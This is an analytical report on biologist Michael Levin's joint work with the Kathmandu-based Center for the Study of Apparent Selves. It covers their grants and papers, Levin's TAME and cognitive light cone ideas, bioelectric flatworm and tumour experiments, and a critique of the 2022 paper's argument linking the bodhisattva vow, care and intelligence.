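# Michael Levin's work with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves

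## Who took part, and what did they produce?

Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells, tissues, organisms and machines pursue goals. Since 2022 he has published with scholars of the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, a small research group in Kathmandu, Nepal, that began by bringing Buddhist philosophy and artificial intelligence together. Their central claim is that care, meaning concern for relieving one's own stress or another's, drives intelligence. Their model of unlimited care is the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who vows to reach awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings.

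### The biologist

Levin earned degrees in computer science and biology, then a doctorate at Harvard, where he studied the molecular basis of left-right asymmetry in the body. According to the biography in his *Collective Intelligence of the Agential Material of Life*, he is Vannevar Bush Distinguished Professor of Biology at Tufts, director of its Allen Discovery Center and associate faculty at Harvard's Wyss Institute. He has more than 430 peer-reviewed publications in developmental biology, computer science and the philosophy of mind, according to the same biography.

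McCormick's profile for LIFE magazine, *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, describes an experiment that gives a fair idea of the work. Researchers in Levin's laboratory briefly disrupted the electrical signals among the cells of a flatworm, an animal that regrows lost parts. The worm grew a second head, with eyes and a brain, where it should have regrown a tail. The researchers had not touched its genes. When they cut off both heads and put the rest of the worm in plain water, two heads grew back, and the same thing happened when they repeated the procedure. The disruption was long over by then, so a non-genetic change in the worm's body must have preserved the new number of heads.

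Levin's explanation is that networks of electrically connected cells store a pattern to build towards. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), the first of the joint papers, describes these networks as holding "pattern memories" that guide growth and form. It treats a body's return to its proper shape as goal-seeking by a collective of cells. On this view, a tissue can solve a problem without a brain, which is the idea Levin brought to Kathmandu.

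### The Center and its members

The Rangjung Yeshe Institute, a school of Buddhist studies founded by the Tibetan teacher Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche, hosts the Center. The institute's *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves* (2020) gives the purpose as exploring Buddhist perspectives on AI and explaining what the two fields can learn from each other. Levin was not one of the research team's four members at that point, but all four later became his co-authors.

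Thomas Doctor, the Center's director, is a scholar and translator of Buddhist philosophy. He has studied at Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling, a monastery in Kathmandu, since the late 1980s, and has translated two Tibetan commentaries on classics of Madhyamaka, the Buddhist school focused on emptiness. The others have very different backgrounds, according to their biographies in Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Panelists for the 12th International Symposium*. Olaf Witkowski, a co-founder of the Center, directs Cross Labs, an AI research institute in Kyoto, and is president of the International Society for Artificial Life, whose field is building and simulating lifelike systems. Elizaveta Solomonova, of McGill University in Montreal, studies dreams, sleep and meditation, particularly states in which waking and dreaming blur. Bill Duane spent nine years as an engineering executive at Google, running the infrastructure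 behind web search and later Google Workspace, then five more there working on employee wellbeing. He leads the Center's strategy and its work on applied AI ethics.

Levin gives only Tufts and the Wyss Institute as his affiliations on the 2022 paper, but he does have a formal role at the Center. The institute's list of panelists for November 2024 names him as the Center's "Developmental Biology and Regenerative Medicine Lead" and includes him in a roundtable of its members. He must have taken up the role after November 2020, when the Center presented its team without him.

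His arrival changed the subject matter, since none of the original four was a developmental biologist. According to Mandalas.life's *About Center for the Study of Apparent Selves*, the group first concentrated on Buddhism and AI, then added developmental and evolutionary biology and arrived at a model of agency it calls the stress-care-intelligence (SCI) loop. By 2024 the roundtable also included Iman Gurung, a physician and electrophysiologist who advises politicians in Nepal, and Paul Colognese, a mathematician who works on detecting and controlling the goals of AI systems.

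### Grants, papers and meetings

The Center has had two grants from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, both led by Doctor. The first, for $233,496, ran from 1 March 2020 to 1 August 2022. The foundation's *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance* describes a plan for a "translational handbook" pairing key Buddhist concepts with practical issues in AI, such as moral decisions and unexpected consequences. The team would then present and test the resulting model through workshops and publications.

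The second grant, from 28 July 2023 to 28 June 2024, was more ambitious. Doctor's team now argued that AI cannot emulate human intelligence without a capacity for care, and wanted to help develop an AI agent with the characteristics of a bodhisattva. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Human Flourishing through Models of Care and Intelligence* gives no amount for the grant but lists the expected outputs: an opening gathering, a period of close collaboration, a final meeting in the Himalayas leading to a collected volume or a special issue of a journal, and some form of storytelling for the technology sector and the general public.

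Two lists from Levin's laboratory help establish what he and the Center did together. The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers*, which runs to 2024, includes two papers with the Center's scholars, the one from 2022 and *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023), with Witkowski as first author. ("Autopoietic" describes a system that produces and maintains itself.) The Center appears once in the Levin Lab's *Audio & Video Interviews*, which runs to March 2026, for a workshop in May 2023. The remaining items come from two notices by the host, Rangjung Yeshe Institute: *Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS), Announcement of First Publication* and *The 12th RYI International Symposium*.

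| Date | Event or publication | Levin's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 November 2020 | Webinar on emptiness, compassion and AI | Not on the panel | Rangjung Yeshe Institute |
| 2022 | Workshop in Nepal | Unconfirmed | Rangjung Yeshe Institute |
| 16 May 2022 | *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, in the journal *Entropy* | Co-author | Doctor and colleagues |
| 9 May 2023 | "Building Bodhisattvas", a public workshop by Cross Labs and the Center | Participant | The Levin Lab |
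| 30 June 2023 | *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology*, online in the journal *Biosystems* (September issue) | Co-author | The Levin Lab |
| Undated, after the 2022 workshop | *Insights*, a collection of essays | Unconfirmed | Rangjung Yeshe Institute |
| 16–17 November 2024 | Symposium in Kathmandu on the scholar-practitioner in the age of AI | On the list for a roundtable | Rangjung Yeshe Institute |

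The first grant led to the planned meetings and papers, but it is doubtful that it produced the handbook. The 2022 paper came out eleven weeks before the grant ended. The closest thing to a handbook is *Insights*, a book in English and Tibetan that grew out of the workshop in Nepal. The Center's scholars made it with Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche. Rangjung Yeshe Institute calls it the Center's "first publication", so the Center presumably had not published a handbook under its own name before then. But the 2020 plan was to bring Buddhist concepts to people who work on AI, whereas *Insights* mostly explains scientific discoveries to religious leaders in short, accessible essays. The announcement does not list individual essayists, so Levin's part in the book is unconfirmed.

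Fewer outputs can be linked to the second grant. The "Building Bodhisattvas" workshop and the 2023 paper both fall in the year between the two grants, so neither is an output of the second. The Center sponsored a symposium in November 2024 that looks like the promised Himalayan meeting, but it took place more than four months after the grant had ended, and neither the foundation nor the institute connects it to the grant. The symposium brought in outside scrutiny from John Dunne, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose talk on the opportunities and challenges of "Bodhisattva AI" was on the programme. The collected volume, the special issue and the storytelling remain unconfirmed.

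Levin gives dozens of talks and interviews a year, and some are easy to mistake for joint work with the Center. Thoughtforms Life's *The Biology of Apparent Selves* has a title that echoes the Center's name, but it is a recording of a talk he gave at a 2025 conference on complex systems and contemplative studies. In April 2024 he took part in an event on communicating with aliens at Cross Labs, Witkowski's institute, which did not involve the Center. In January 2026 he joined a discussion of AI and human agency at the Princeton Institute for Hasidic Thought, so his engagement with religious traditions extends beyond Buddhism. Buddhistdoor Global's *Building Bodhisattvas* shares its name with the 2023 workshop but is a separate article, from a series by speakers at a Taipei conference on Buddhism, consciousness and AI.

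Levin (2026) most recently set out his own position in *Ingressing Minds*, a solo paper published that September. He proposes that both bodies and machines take form from non-physical patterns, and that some of these patterns, which lie on the same spectrum as the truths of mathematics, are kinds of minds. Nothing in the two joint papers commits the Center's scholars to this view.

### The Buddhist terms, and diverse intelligence

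The word "apparent" in the Center's name points to the doctrine of *no-self*, the Buddhist teaching that nobody who looks for a single, lasting, controlling self will find one. Buddhists who hold this accept that there seem to be selves. A monk named Nāgasena long ago compared the self to a chariot. "Chariot" is a useful name for the wheels, axle and frame when they are arranged in a certain way, but the chariot is not an extra item among those parts.

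The "controlling" part of the definition is the least familiar, and Doctor and colleagues argue that no such control exists. To choose your next thought, you would have to know it beforehand, so you would only be rethinking something you had already thought. The alternative is an endless line of earlier controllers, each responsible for the next. They conclude that control of one's mind from moment to moment makes no sense, although a person can change, through long practice, the kinds of thoughts that tend to arise. This quick argument works best against an extreme picture in which choosing a thought means previewing it. A defender of the self could reject that picture and keep a looser notion of control.

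*Duḥkha* is a Sanskrit word usually translated as "suffering" or "dissatisfaction". It covers not only pain but also the general condition of beings who are never quite content and whose craving keeps them acting. In the joint papers it is translated as "stress", a technical term for the gap between the state a system is in and the state it works towards. This translation is important to the papers' connection between Buddhism and biology, because a cell can have this kind of stress whether or not it feels anything.

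*Emptiness* (Sanskrit *śūnyatā*) is a concept from Mahāyāna Buddhism, the broad tradition that includes Tibetan Buddhism. It extends the analysis of the self to everything else, so that nothing exists independently or has a fixed essence. For instance, an act of recognition needs someone who recognises and something to recognise, and each of the three is what it is only in relation to the other two. People and objects still appear and matter in daily life, so emptiness does not mean that nothing exists.

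In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a *bodhisattva* is someone who has vowed to reach awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues give the vow as "for the sake of all sentient life, I shall achieve awakening". Awakening here includes omniscience, knowledge of all things throughout space and time, which the bodhisattva wants in order to help others. The vow therefore joins care for beings with insight into how things are. An ordinary person can take it in a ceremony at the beginning of the path. It changes the scope of what they have undertaken to care about, but not their abilities.

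Traditional teaching links the vow to no-self. Someone who sees that their own self is only an appearance has no reason to give it special attention, and can extend the care that used to centre on one individual to every apparent individual alike. But the same insight may seem to take away the people one was supposed to care for. The authors list this problem, "the feasibility of genuine care in a world without real individuals", among the perennial issues of contemporary Buddhist philosophy, and hope their work will contribute to the discussion.

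The term *diverse intelligence* comes from the scientific side. It means the study of problem-solving in any system, whatever the system is made of and however it came about, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation classed Doctor's first project under that heading. Researchers in the field need a way to compare very different things. Octopuses and dogs are hard to compare because their bodies and surroundings differ so much, but both have evolutionary relatives whose behaviour gives some idea of what to expect. A xenobot, a tiny organism that researchers assemble from frog skin cells, has no history of natural selection in that form. A hybrot, in which living brain tissue controls an artificial body, is stranger still. For cases like these, Doctor and colleagues use the working definition that a system is intelligent to the degree that it can reach a goal, in some space of possible states,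 despite changing circumstances and new obstacles. This definition does not mention brains or ancestry.

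## What does Levin's framework say about minds and selves?

The 2022 joint paper's definition of intelligence could in principle cover almost anything. Levin uses a framework called TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere) to work out where the definition applies and how far. The framework is meant for comparing and influencing very different kinds of minds by experiment. In the paper of the same name, Levin (2022) starts from three commitments: cognition comes in degrees, neither material nor origin settles whether a system has it, and only experiments can show how much it has.

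Levin argues from evolution and development that cognition comes in degrees. No parent without any cognition ever had offspring that suddenly had it, and no embryo acquires preferences in an instant. Engineering makes a sharp line even harder to draw. Researchers can already connect living neurons to robots, and Levin imagines the whole range from a human brain with 5% machinery to a robot with 5% brain cells. Anyone who thinks that only living things really have preferences would have to say at which percentage preferences begin. This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it does not establish that every simple system has a little cognition, just as the lack of an exact number of hairs separating bald heads from hairy ones does not mean that every head has some hair.

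Levin's framework doesn't rule out a mind because of what a system is made of or how it originated. He sees evolution as a short-sighted search that modifies cells without aiming to produce minds. If such a process can produce them, he argues, engineers with a wider choice of materials should be able to as well.

Levin would judge how much agency a system has by what it takes to change its behaviour. To change a mechanical clock, you have to rework its parts. To change what a thermostat does, you only have to reset the temperature, without knowing how the heating works. A rat responds to rewards and punishments, and a person may change course on hearing a good reason. Levin calls this range the "axis of persuadability". For him, the right description of a system is the one that lets an experimenter predict and influence it most efficiently. People can train a pigeon to tell videos of dancing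 from videos of martial arts, but Levin doubts that anyone alive today will get the same result by controlling its neurons one by one. A thermos flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but this test gives no reason to say that it knows which is which, because that assumption doesn't help anyone make better flasks.

The approach is a variant of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict its behavior. In Levin's version, agency depends partly on the observer, and new experiments can always change the estimate of how much agency a system has. Levin mostly sets consciousness aside here, although he thinks sentience is tied to goal-directed activity.

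In Levin's framework, a self is a system that can pursue goals, hold memories and learn from reward at a larger scale than any of its parts can. When a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, the cells in its paw touch the lever and the cells in its gut receive the food, but only the rat as a whole connects the two. Selves can contain other selves, and they can survive drastic changes to the body. Some of a caterpillar's memories last after its brain is rebuilt into a moth's. A flatworm that regrows from the tail of a trained worm retains some of what the original worm learned, even though it had to grow a new brain.

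### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares selves by the size of their goals. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) introduced the cognitive light cone, the extent in space and time of the largest goals that a system can pursue. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains the events that a signal from a given point could reach or could have come from. Levin draws the cognitive version with time on one axis and the three dimensions of space combined on the other. Memory extends the shape into the past, and anticipation into the future.

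A bacterium has a very small cone. It swims towards food by comparing the concentration around it with the concentration a moment earlier, so its goals concern its immediate surroundings and the next few moments. A dog remembers far more and can care about what happens nearby, but Levin thinks it can't care about events two weeks away or several miles off. People remember things for a lifetime and plan decades ahead. Some worry about the eventual fate of the sun, so human goals can extend far beyond a human life.

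The distances on the cone diagram represent the size of a system's goals, not how far it can see, hear or smell. A dog may hear thunder from miles away but be unable to pursue any goal concerning the place where the storm is. Levin's 2019 definition was less clear about this because it set the boundary by the events that a system can "measure, model, and try to affect", and measuring involves the senses. He made the distinction explicit in 2022.

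Levin calls the cone semi-quantitative, and so far his boundaries for the dog and the human are rough estimates. He sets no upper limit on the cone's size. In the 2019 paper he wondered whether the Buddhist idea of Buddhahood describes a being with a cone large enough for it to concern itself directly with the welfare of countless individuals. The first joint paper, which came more than two years later, splits the cone into what an agent cares about and what it can physically reach.

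### How cells form a larger self

Levin's explanation of how small selves become larger ones starts from multiscale competency, the idea that living things are made of parts that each solve problems at their own level. In a newt's kidney, for example, a cross-section of a tubule normally has eight to ten cells around its central channel. When researchers made the cells larger, fewer of them formed a tubule of the usual width. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form the tubule, using a different molecular mechanism. Flatworms can also adapt to barium, which blocks the potassium channels in their cells and makes their heads burst. They soon grow new heads that barium does not harm. They never meet barium in the wild, yet according to Levin their cells cope by changing the activity of relatively few genes.

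Levin's main candidate for what brings such parts together in the service of a common goal is the gap junction, a protein channel that joins the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. A chemical signal from another cell ordinarily arrives at receptors on the outside of a cell, so the cell can respond to it as something external. A signal that passes through a gap junction bypasses those receptors. If damage causes a sudden rise in calcium in one cell, for example, the calcium can pass through a gap junction into a neighbouring cell. Nothing about the calcium indicates where it came from, so the neighbour reacts as if the damage were its own. Levin describes this as a false memory for the neighbour but a true one for the group, since part of the group was damaged.

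When many cells are connected in this way, a problem in one place changes how distant cells behave. The group can sense conditions over a wider area than any one cell, store a more complex pattern and act on a larger scale. A lone cell might react to the wrong acidity around it, while the cells of a transplanted salamander limb can adjust the number of fingers to suit the limb's new position, a goal that makes no sense for a single cell. Cooperation also becomes hard to avoid, because any harm a cell does to its neighbour comes straight back to it.

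Gap junctions are known to carry small molecules and electrical signals between cells, but the idea that they create a larger self is Levin's hypothesis. "Memory" and "ownership" here need only mean that a cell's state changes and carries no trace of where the change began.

### The flatworm experiment

The best-known evidence that groups of cells store such patterns comes from the two-headed flatworms. For *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Of 593 trunks, 25% grew a head at each end and 72% grew into worms that looked normal. The rest had no eyes and no clear shape.

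The researchers first assumed that octanol had not affected the normal-looking worms. But when they cut 155 of these worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, 23% grew two heads, which untreated pieces of this size never do. Before the second cut, the worms had the same tissues, stem-cell distribution and markers of gene activity as untreated worms. But the voltage across their cell membranes was different, and at the tail end it resembled that of a head.

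Durant and colleagues then tried to reverse the change by cutting two-headed worms and treating them with a drug that alters membrane voltage. Of 102 worms, 34% grew back with one head and continued to do so through at least four rounds of cutting. Every worm in the control group stayed two-headed.

Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) presented the work as a possible alternative to gene editing for controlling regeneration. The experiment is good evidence that briefly disrupting electrical signals can permanently change later growth, and that changing the voltage can sometimes reverse the effect. It is less clear where the worm stores the pattern. The voltage dye showed only the outermost layers of tissue, and Durant and colleagues allow that undiscovered genes or other non-genetic mechanisms may play a part.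 Their voltage measurements also focused on worms that went on to grow two heads, so the measurements do not show whether voltage predicts which worms will grow them. Whether the stored pattern counts as a goal is a matter of interpretation.

### Cancer as a shrinking self

Levin thinks that a self can shrink as well as grow. Healthy cells work to maintain an organ or a whole body for decades. If a cell's gap junctions close, it loses the signals that tie it to the group and goes back to living as its single-celled ancestors did, multiplying as much as it can and moving to wherever conditions are best. The rest of the body becomes merely its environment. Its goals shrink in space from a body to one cell, and in time from decades to perhaps a year, since a tumour may kill the body it lives in. Levin insists that cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones, but have smaller selves.

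One prediction is that restoring a cell's electrical state could suppress a tumour even if the mutation behind it remains. Chernet, Adams and colleagues tested this in frog embryos in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* (2016). They injected each embryo with genetic instructions for a mutated form of the human protein KRAS, which causes tumour-like growths. They also injected instructions for a light-sensitive protein that makes the inside of a cell more negative, which counteracts a voltage change typical of tumours. After 24 hours of pulsed light, 32% fewer embryos developed growths than in the unlit group. With a second light-sensitive protein, the reduction was 31%. When the researchers switched on the light only after growths had formed, the growths returned to normal in 31% more embryos. Three cancer drugs tested for comparison made no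 difference.

The two proteins move ions in different ways and had nearly the same effect, so voltage is the most likely cause. But the treatment would not transfer directly to people. One protein makes frog cells more negative only because the embryos live in water with very little salt, and in mammalian neurons it does the opposite. The experiment supports a role for voltage in tumours, which is only part of Levin's account. It did not measure the size of any cell's goals.

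An earlier experiment from the same laboratory is hard to reconcile with the rest. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) found that gap junctions still connected the tumour to healthy tissue in all five embryos they checked. Blocking gap junctions made tumours less common, although the idea of a shrinking self would lead us to expect more. Normally 35% of embryos with the mutated gene developed tumours. Blocking the junctions on the side opposite the tumour lowered this by 15.8 percentage points, and blocking them on the tumour's side lowered it by 6.6. Adding permanently open junctions away from the tumour, or throughout the embryo, raised it by 6.4 to 11.4 points.

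Chernet, Fields and Levin explain their results with a model in which the two sides of the embryo exchange signals that restrain cell division. They also cite work that better fits the idea of the shrinking self, including a study in which mice without one gap junction protein had 25 times the usual rate of spontaneous liver tumours. Communication between cells clearly matters in cancer, but more of it is not always protective. The evidence on voltage also calls for some caution, because *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* (2026) describes abnormal voltage as a consequence of cancer-causing signals and, in certain contexts, also a cause of malignant behaviour.

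### Sharing stress

Levin suggests that cells can share problems through stress, in the technical sense of distance from a goal state, as well as through gap junctions. Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, consider a misplaced cell whose neighbours are already in the right place and so have no reason to move. If the misplaced cell leaks its stress molecules, its neighbours' stress rises and they become readier to move. The misplaced cell can then get past, and stress falls in all the cells. They cooperate without altruism, since each is only reducing its own stress.

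Shreesha and Levin simulated the process on a grid of 30 by 30 cells that had to form a smiling face from a scrambled start. They compared three populations over 1,000 generations. In the first, cells could move and share stress. In the second, they could move but not share stress. In the third, called "hardwired", they could not move, so the pattern could improve only through mutation and selection. The population that shared stress completed the face by about generation 400. At generation 1,000, the hardwired population had a fitness score of 0.975, where 1 is a perfect match, and the population that moved without sharing stress had 0.91. On a 50-by-50 grid, no population finished in the time available, and the one that shared stress did no better than the hardwired one.

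Much of the advantage comes from a rule the researchers wrote into the program. A moving cell that cannot share stress stops when it meets a correctly placed cell, whereas one that can share stress gets a temporary tunnel through, and the correctly placed cell stays in place. The simulation therefore shows how useful it would be for neighbours to make way, but it hardly tests whether shared stress would make them do so. In 2024 Shreesha and Levin were still looking for the mechanism in living tissue.

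Shreesha and Levin also conclude that sharing stress enlarges a cell's cognitive light cone. At the first step of development, a cell could displace another up to 30 units away with stress sharing, but only up to 5 units away without it. However, these distances measure how far a cell's effects reach, and Levin had said two years earlier that the cone does not represent this. Shreesha and Levin judged that an observer with a map of the stressed cells would be unlikely to work out which picture the cells were forming. Inferring a tissue's goal may be even harder in a real embryo, where no programmer has set the target.

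### Do cells really have goals?

A biologist could accept all these results and still reject the talk of goals. The classic statement of this objection is Morgan's canon, the Victorian psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. A critic can say that the flatworm's cells form an electrical circuit with two stable states. One drug pushes the circuit out of its usual state and another pushes it back. Once we know that, we predict nothing more by adding that the cells remember two heads or are trying to build them. The critic can also point out that a thermostat has goals by Levin's definition, which suggests the definition is too loose.

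Levin accepts the thermostat as a simple case of goal-directed activity. He argues that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from something very simple, and that a circuit that holds a temperature steady is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He responds to Morgan's canon by arguing that it guards only against overestimating a system's abilities. Researchers can also underestimate them, and miss out on experiments and treatments as a result. For example, biologists usually treat networks of genes as mechanisms that they can change only by rewiring them, and anyone who had ruled out learning in advance would not have tested for it. Yet computer models of these networks can learn by association.

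Levin goes too far when he claims that there is no such thing as anthropomorphising because humans have no unique essence to project onto other things. Even if having a mind is a matter of degree, people can overestimate how much of a mind something has, as Levin himself acknowledges when he warns against attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats.

TAME's own test for talk of goals is whether it leads to better prediction and control. Such talk has certainly been useful. Levin's team thought of the worm's anatomy as something like a thermostat, which led them to look for a stored target they could reset. But a useful way of thinking need not be literally true, and the circuit they have since found explains the result just as well. Stronger evidence would be a case in which training works and rewiring does not. Levin has proposed looking for one by using rewards such as nutrients and punishments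 such as shocks to teach tissue to grow a particular structure, but this was still untested in 2022. He also concedes that other scientists can pursue his ideas about bioelectricity without accepting "minds everywhere".

### Minds from a Platonic space

By 2025 Levin was asking where the patterns that bodies build towards come from. Evolution is the obvious answer for an ordinary flatworm, but xenobots have no evolutionary history. In *Ingressing Minds*, he places these patterns, including minds, in a non-physical "Platonic space". On this view, a body or machine gives a mind a way into the physical world rather than creating it.

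Levin presented the idea in his 2025 talk "The Biology of Apparent Selves", subtitled "Bioengineering Model Systems for the Contemplative Sciences". According to the chapter list from Thoughtforms Life, he begins with TAME, then covers bioelectric goals, regeneration and the survival of memory through metamorphosis. He goes on to discuss xenobots and anthrobots, their counterparts made from human cells, and spends about nine of the talk's 52 minutes on "Platonic Patterns and Minds".

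Xenobots are weaker support for this than they may seem. Although xenobots themselves did not evolve, their cells did, and familiar cells in a new arrangement can behave in new ways through ordinary physics. Levin can reply that mathematical facts also shape what the cells do, and that no physical event made those facts true. Many people would accept that, but the claim that some of these patterns are minds goes much further, and none of the worm, tumour or simulation results depends on that claim.

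The proposal would belong in TAME if it led to experiments that a purely physical account would not suggest. Levin seems to want such experiments, since his website lists a June 2026 talk, at a conference of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Platonism, on model systems for studying what the Platonic space provides. The proposal is harder than TAME to reconcile with the Buddhist teaching of emptiness, because that teaching seems to rule out a pattern that exists independently, whether or not any body expresses it.

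## How did the 2022 paper join this framework to Buddhist ideas, and does its argument hold?

Levin's cognitive light cone measures a self by the size of its goals. In the 2022 paper, Doctor and colleagues add that stress drives a self to pursue goals. They define stress as the gap between a system's state and its goal, or between the goals of its different parts. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the degree to which a system can identify stress and work to relieve it. A bacterium short of sugar has stress in this sense, and so does a person worried about the climate in 2100. The person's stress concerns a far larger state of affairs, which Doctor and colleagues take as a mark of a more advanced mind.

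"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" aims to bring biology and Buddhism together on equal terms, so it lets words such as "stress", "care" and "self" take on new meanings. This makes connections easier to find, but it also makes it easier for a word to change meaning partway through an argument.

### Stress as duḥkha

Doctor and colleagues call stress a "compelling translation" of duḥkha because both keep beings striving. A body must keep correcting its temperature for as long as it lives, much as craving is never lastingly satisfied.

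But the two have different causes and cures. According to *Awakening as a Trait-Level Transformation of Consciousness* (2026), the early Buddhist discourses attribute suffering to ignorance and to the habit of treating one's body, feelings, perceptions, mental formations and consciousness as "mine" or "what I am". Liberation comes when this identification stops. A thermostat in a cold room has a gap to close, but it doesn't identify with anything. Heating the room closes the gap, whereas on the Buddhist diagnosis a person can get everything they want and still have the cause of duḥkha.

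This matters most for the bodhisattva, who wants every being in the universe to flourish and so faces a bigger gap than anyone else. By the paper's definition, the vow should produce the most stressed being there is, yet Buddhists expect the path to lead out of duḥkha. The paper accepts part of this consequence. It warns that greater intelligence brings more problems and never delivers lasting peace, and it presents the vow as gladly accepting a project without end.

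A later essay on Buddhistdoor Global, by a member of the Center's team, comes closer to the tradition by linking stress to the mistaken perception of fixed identities. It suggests that a system that understood emptiness would not be bound by stress as we usually think of it. But this requires distinguishing the gap that remains as long as there is anything left to do from the distress of someone who takes that gap personally, and only the gap clearly applies to a cell.

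### Selves as processes

The framework fits the Buddhist idea of no-self better. Doctor and colleagues describe an agent as a self-reinforcing process that keeps returning to its goal, with no permanent thing underlying it. Its boundary moves when its goals change, as when a cancer cell stops contributing to the body. They connect this with the Buddhist view of intention as a form of *karman*, or action, that helps construct the world a being lives in. In their model, an agent's goals likewise shape the agent itself.

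"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" also suggests how an agent that monitors and reduces its own stress could come to care about others. Agents use the same machinery to model other selves as they use to model their own, so such an agent would need only to turn some of its sensors outward. But an agent can sense another's stress without wanting to relieve it, as a wolf does when it notices which deer is tiring. For the proposal to work, the agent has to treat the other's stress as something to reduce, as it does its own, and the paper doesn't explain what would make that happen.

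### What an agent cares about and what it can reach

Doctor and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of light cone. The physical light cone contains the states an agent can reach from its present one, or could have come from, given the laws or rules that govern it. The Care light cone contains the states the agent cares about, whether or not it can reach them. For example, a person can care about the inhabitants of a planet too far away to visit or signal. The states an agent cares about need not form a cone, and the paper describes a "historian", who cares mostly about the past, and a "futurist", who cares about scattered future scenarios.

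Their worked example is chess. Each point on the diagram is an arrangement of the pieces, and the physical cone contains every arrangement that legal moves can produce from the current one. Suppose a player hopes for a ladder checkmate, in which two rooks, or a rook and the queen, drive the enemy king to the edge of the board row by row. If the player has lost the queen, both rooks and every pawn (a pawn that crosses the board can become a new queen or rook), the position the player cares about is out of reach. Legal moves may also lead to a position that the player never considers, which is within reach but outside the player's care.

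For someone who has just taken the bodhisattva vow, the authors draw a human physical cone surrounded on every side by care.

### From the vow to intelligence

The paper's main argument has three premises:

1. The bodhisattva vow extends care to all beings everywhere and at all times, so it makes care unlimited.
2. How far an agent's care extends sets the size of its light cone.
3. The size of the light cone measures intelligence.

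Doctor and colleagues conclude that the vow creates an "immediate link to open-ended, and thus infinite, intelligence". They think this explains why the tradition calls such a vow "the root of omniscience", although it sounds more like a promise to be good than a way to gain knowledge.

A vow alone cannot make someone more intelligent. The 2022 paper defines intelligence as a capacity, and it concedes that a person who takes the vow in a ceremony will in many ways carry on as before. A first-year medical student who vows to cure every disease has taken on an enormous goal without learning any more medicine. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) links the cone to problem-solving ability only "as a first approximation". Its example compares a bacterium that tracks nearby sugar with a human who can buy sugar for a cake or work towards stable world food prices over the coming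 century. The human has both larger goals and greater abilities than the bacterium, whereas a new bodhisattva gains infinite care but no new ability.

The argument uses "care" to mean commitment when discussing the vow, but foresight in the chess example. There, a reachable position can fall outside a player's care because the player can't read far enough ahead. A perfect player who saw every possibility would have a Care light cone covering every board, including many defeats the player doesn't want. A vow can make commitment unlimited overnight, but it can't provide foresight, and of the two, only foresight is a fair measure of skill at chess. The argument needs a single meaning of "care" that makes all three premises true, and the paper doesn't supply one. At one point it describes an agent's area of concern as what the agent is "willing and able" to spend energy on. That meaning would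 tie care to intelligence, but then the vow would no longer make care infinite.

The paper's best answer is that the vow starts a process. A bodhisattva adopts the goal of having larger goals. Wider care brings more problems into view, working on them develops intelligence, and greater intelligence reveals further problems. The paper acknowledges that this cycle can break down. A long-term commitment is also the kind of control over the mind that the paper's view permits.

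Buddhist writers give this answer some support. Śāntideva, the eighth-century Indian author of a classic guide to the bodhisattva path, distinguishes the aspiration to awaken from active engagement in the path. In a translation by the philosopher Jay Garfield, he compares them to planning a trip to a place and having been there. Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 1.15* collects Tibetan commentaries on the distinction. In one, Gyaltsap Je (1364–1432) puts three "countless great eons" between the proper start of the training and awakening. According to a note to the English translation, the resolve a person makes in a ritual is not yet actual *bodhicitta*, the mind set on awakening. Kunzang Palden (1862–1943) regards the resolve as unstable when it comes only from the influence of a spiritual friend.

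Vows can change people, but they seem to need a good deal of support. *Vows Without a Self* (Berryman, Chadha and Nichols, 2023) studies the Theravāda monastic code, which has 227 rules for monks and 311 for nuns. The rules define violations and penalties in detail, new monks spend five years with a mentor, and the community recites the whole code every fortnight. The bodhisattva vow is far less specific, although it comes with subsidiary vows. Berryman and colleagues report that Garfield connects these with virtues such as generosity, patience and effort.

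If the vow works like this, training produces the new abilities and care motivates people to keep training. That is plausible, but it makes the conclusion a causal claim, and the 2022 paper offers no evidence that agents with wider concerns become better at solving problems. Wider concern might even make them worse at it by spreading their limited attention over too many problems. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the paper in support of the much stronger idea that scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become "synonymous", but they can't be synonymous if compassion is only a reason to develop intelligence.

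Unlimited care also conflicts with Doctor and colleagues' claim that goals cease to exist when the Care light cone shrinks to a point or grows to cover every possible state. The bodhisattva's care covers every state, so by that claim a bodhisattva should have no goals. Yet the vow is a goal, and the argument depends on its being the largest one possible.

This result may fit the view of intelligence in "Biology, Buddhism, and AI." The paper contrasts intelligence as care with the pursuit of predefined goals, and it describes a bodhisattva as acting spontaneously after seeing that agent, action and object depend on one another. It also keeps the new bodhisattva within a human physical cone, so the diagram still represents a being in particular circumstances. Neither point explains how an agent without goals could be intelligent in a framework that defines intelligence by goals.

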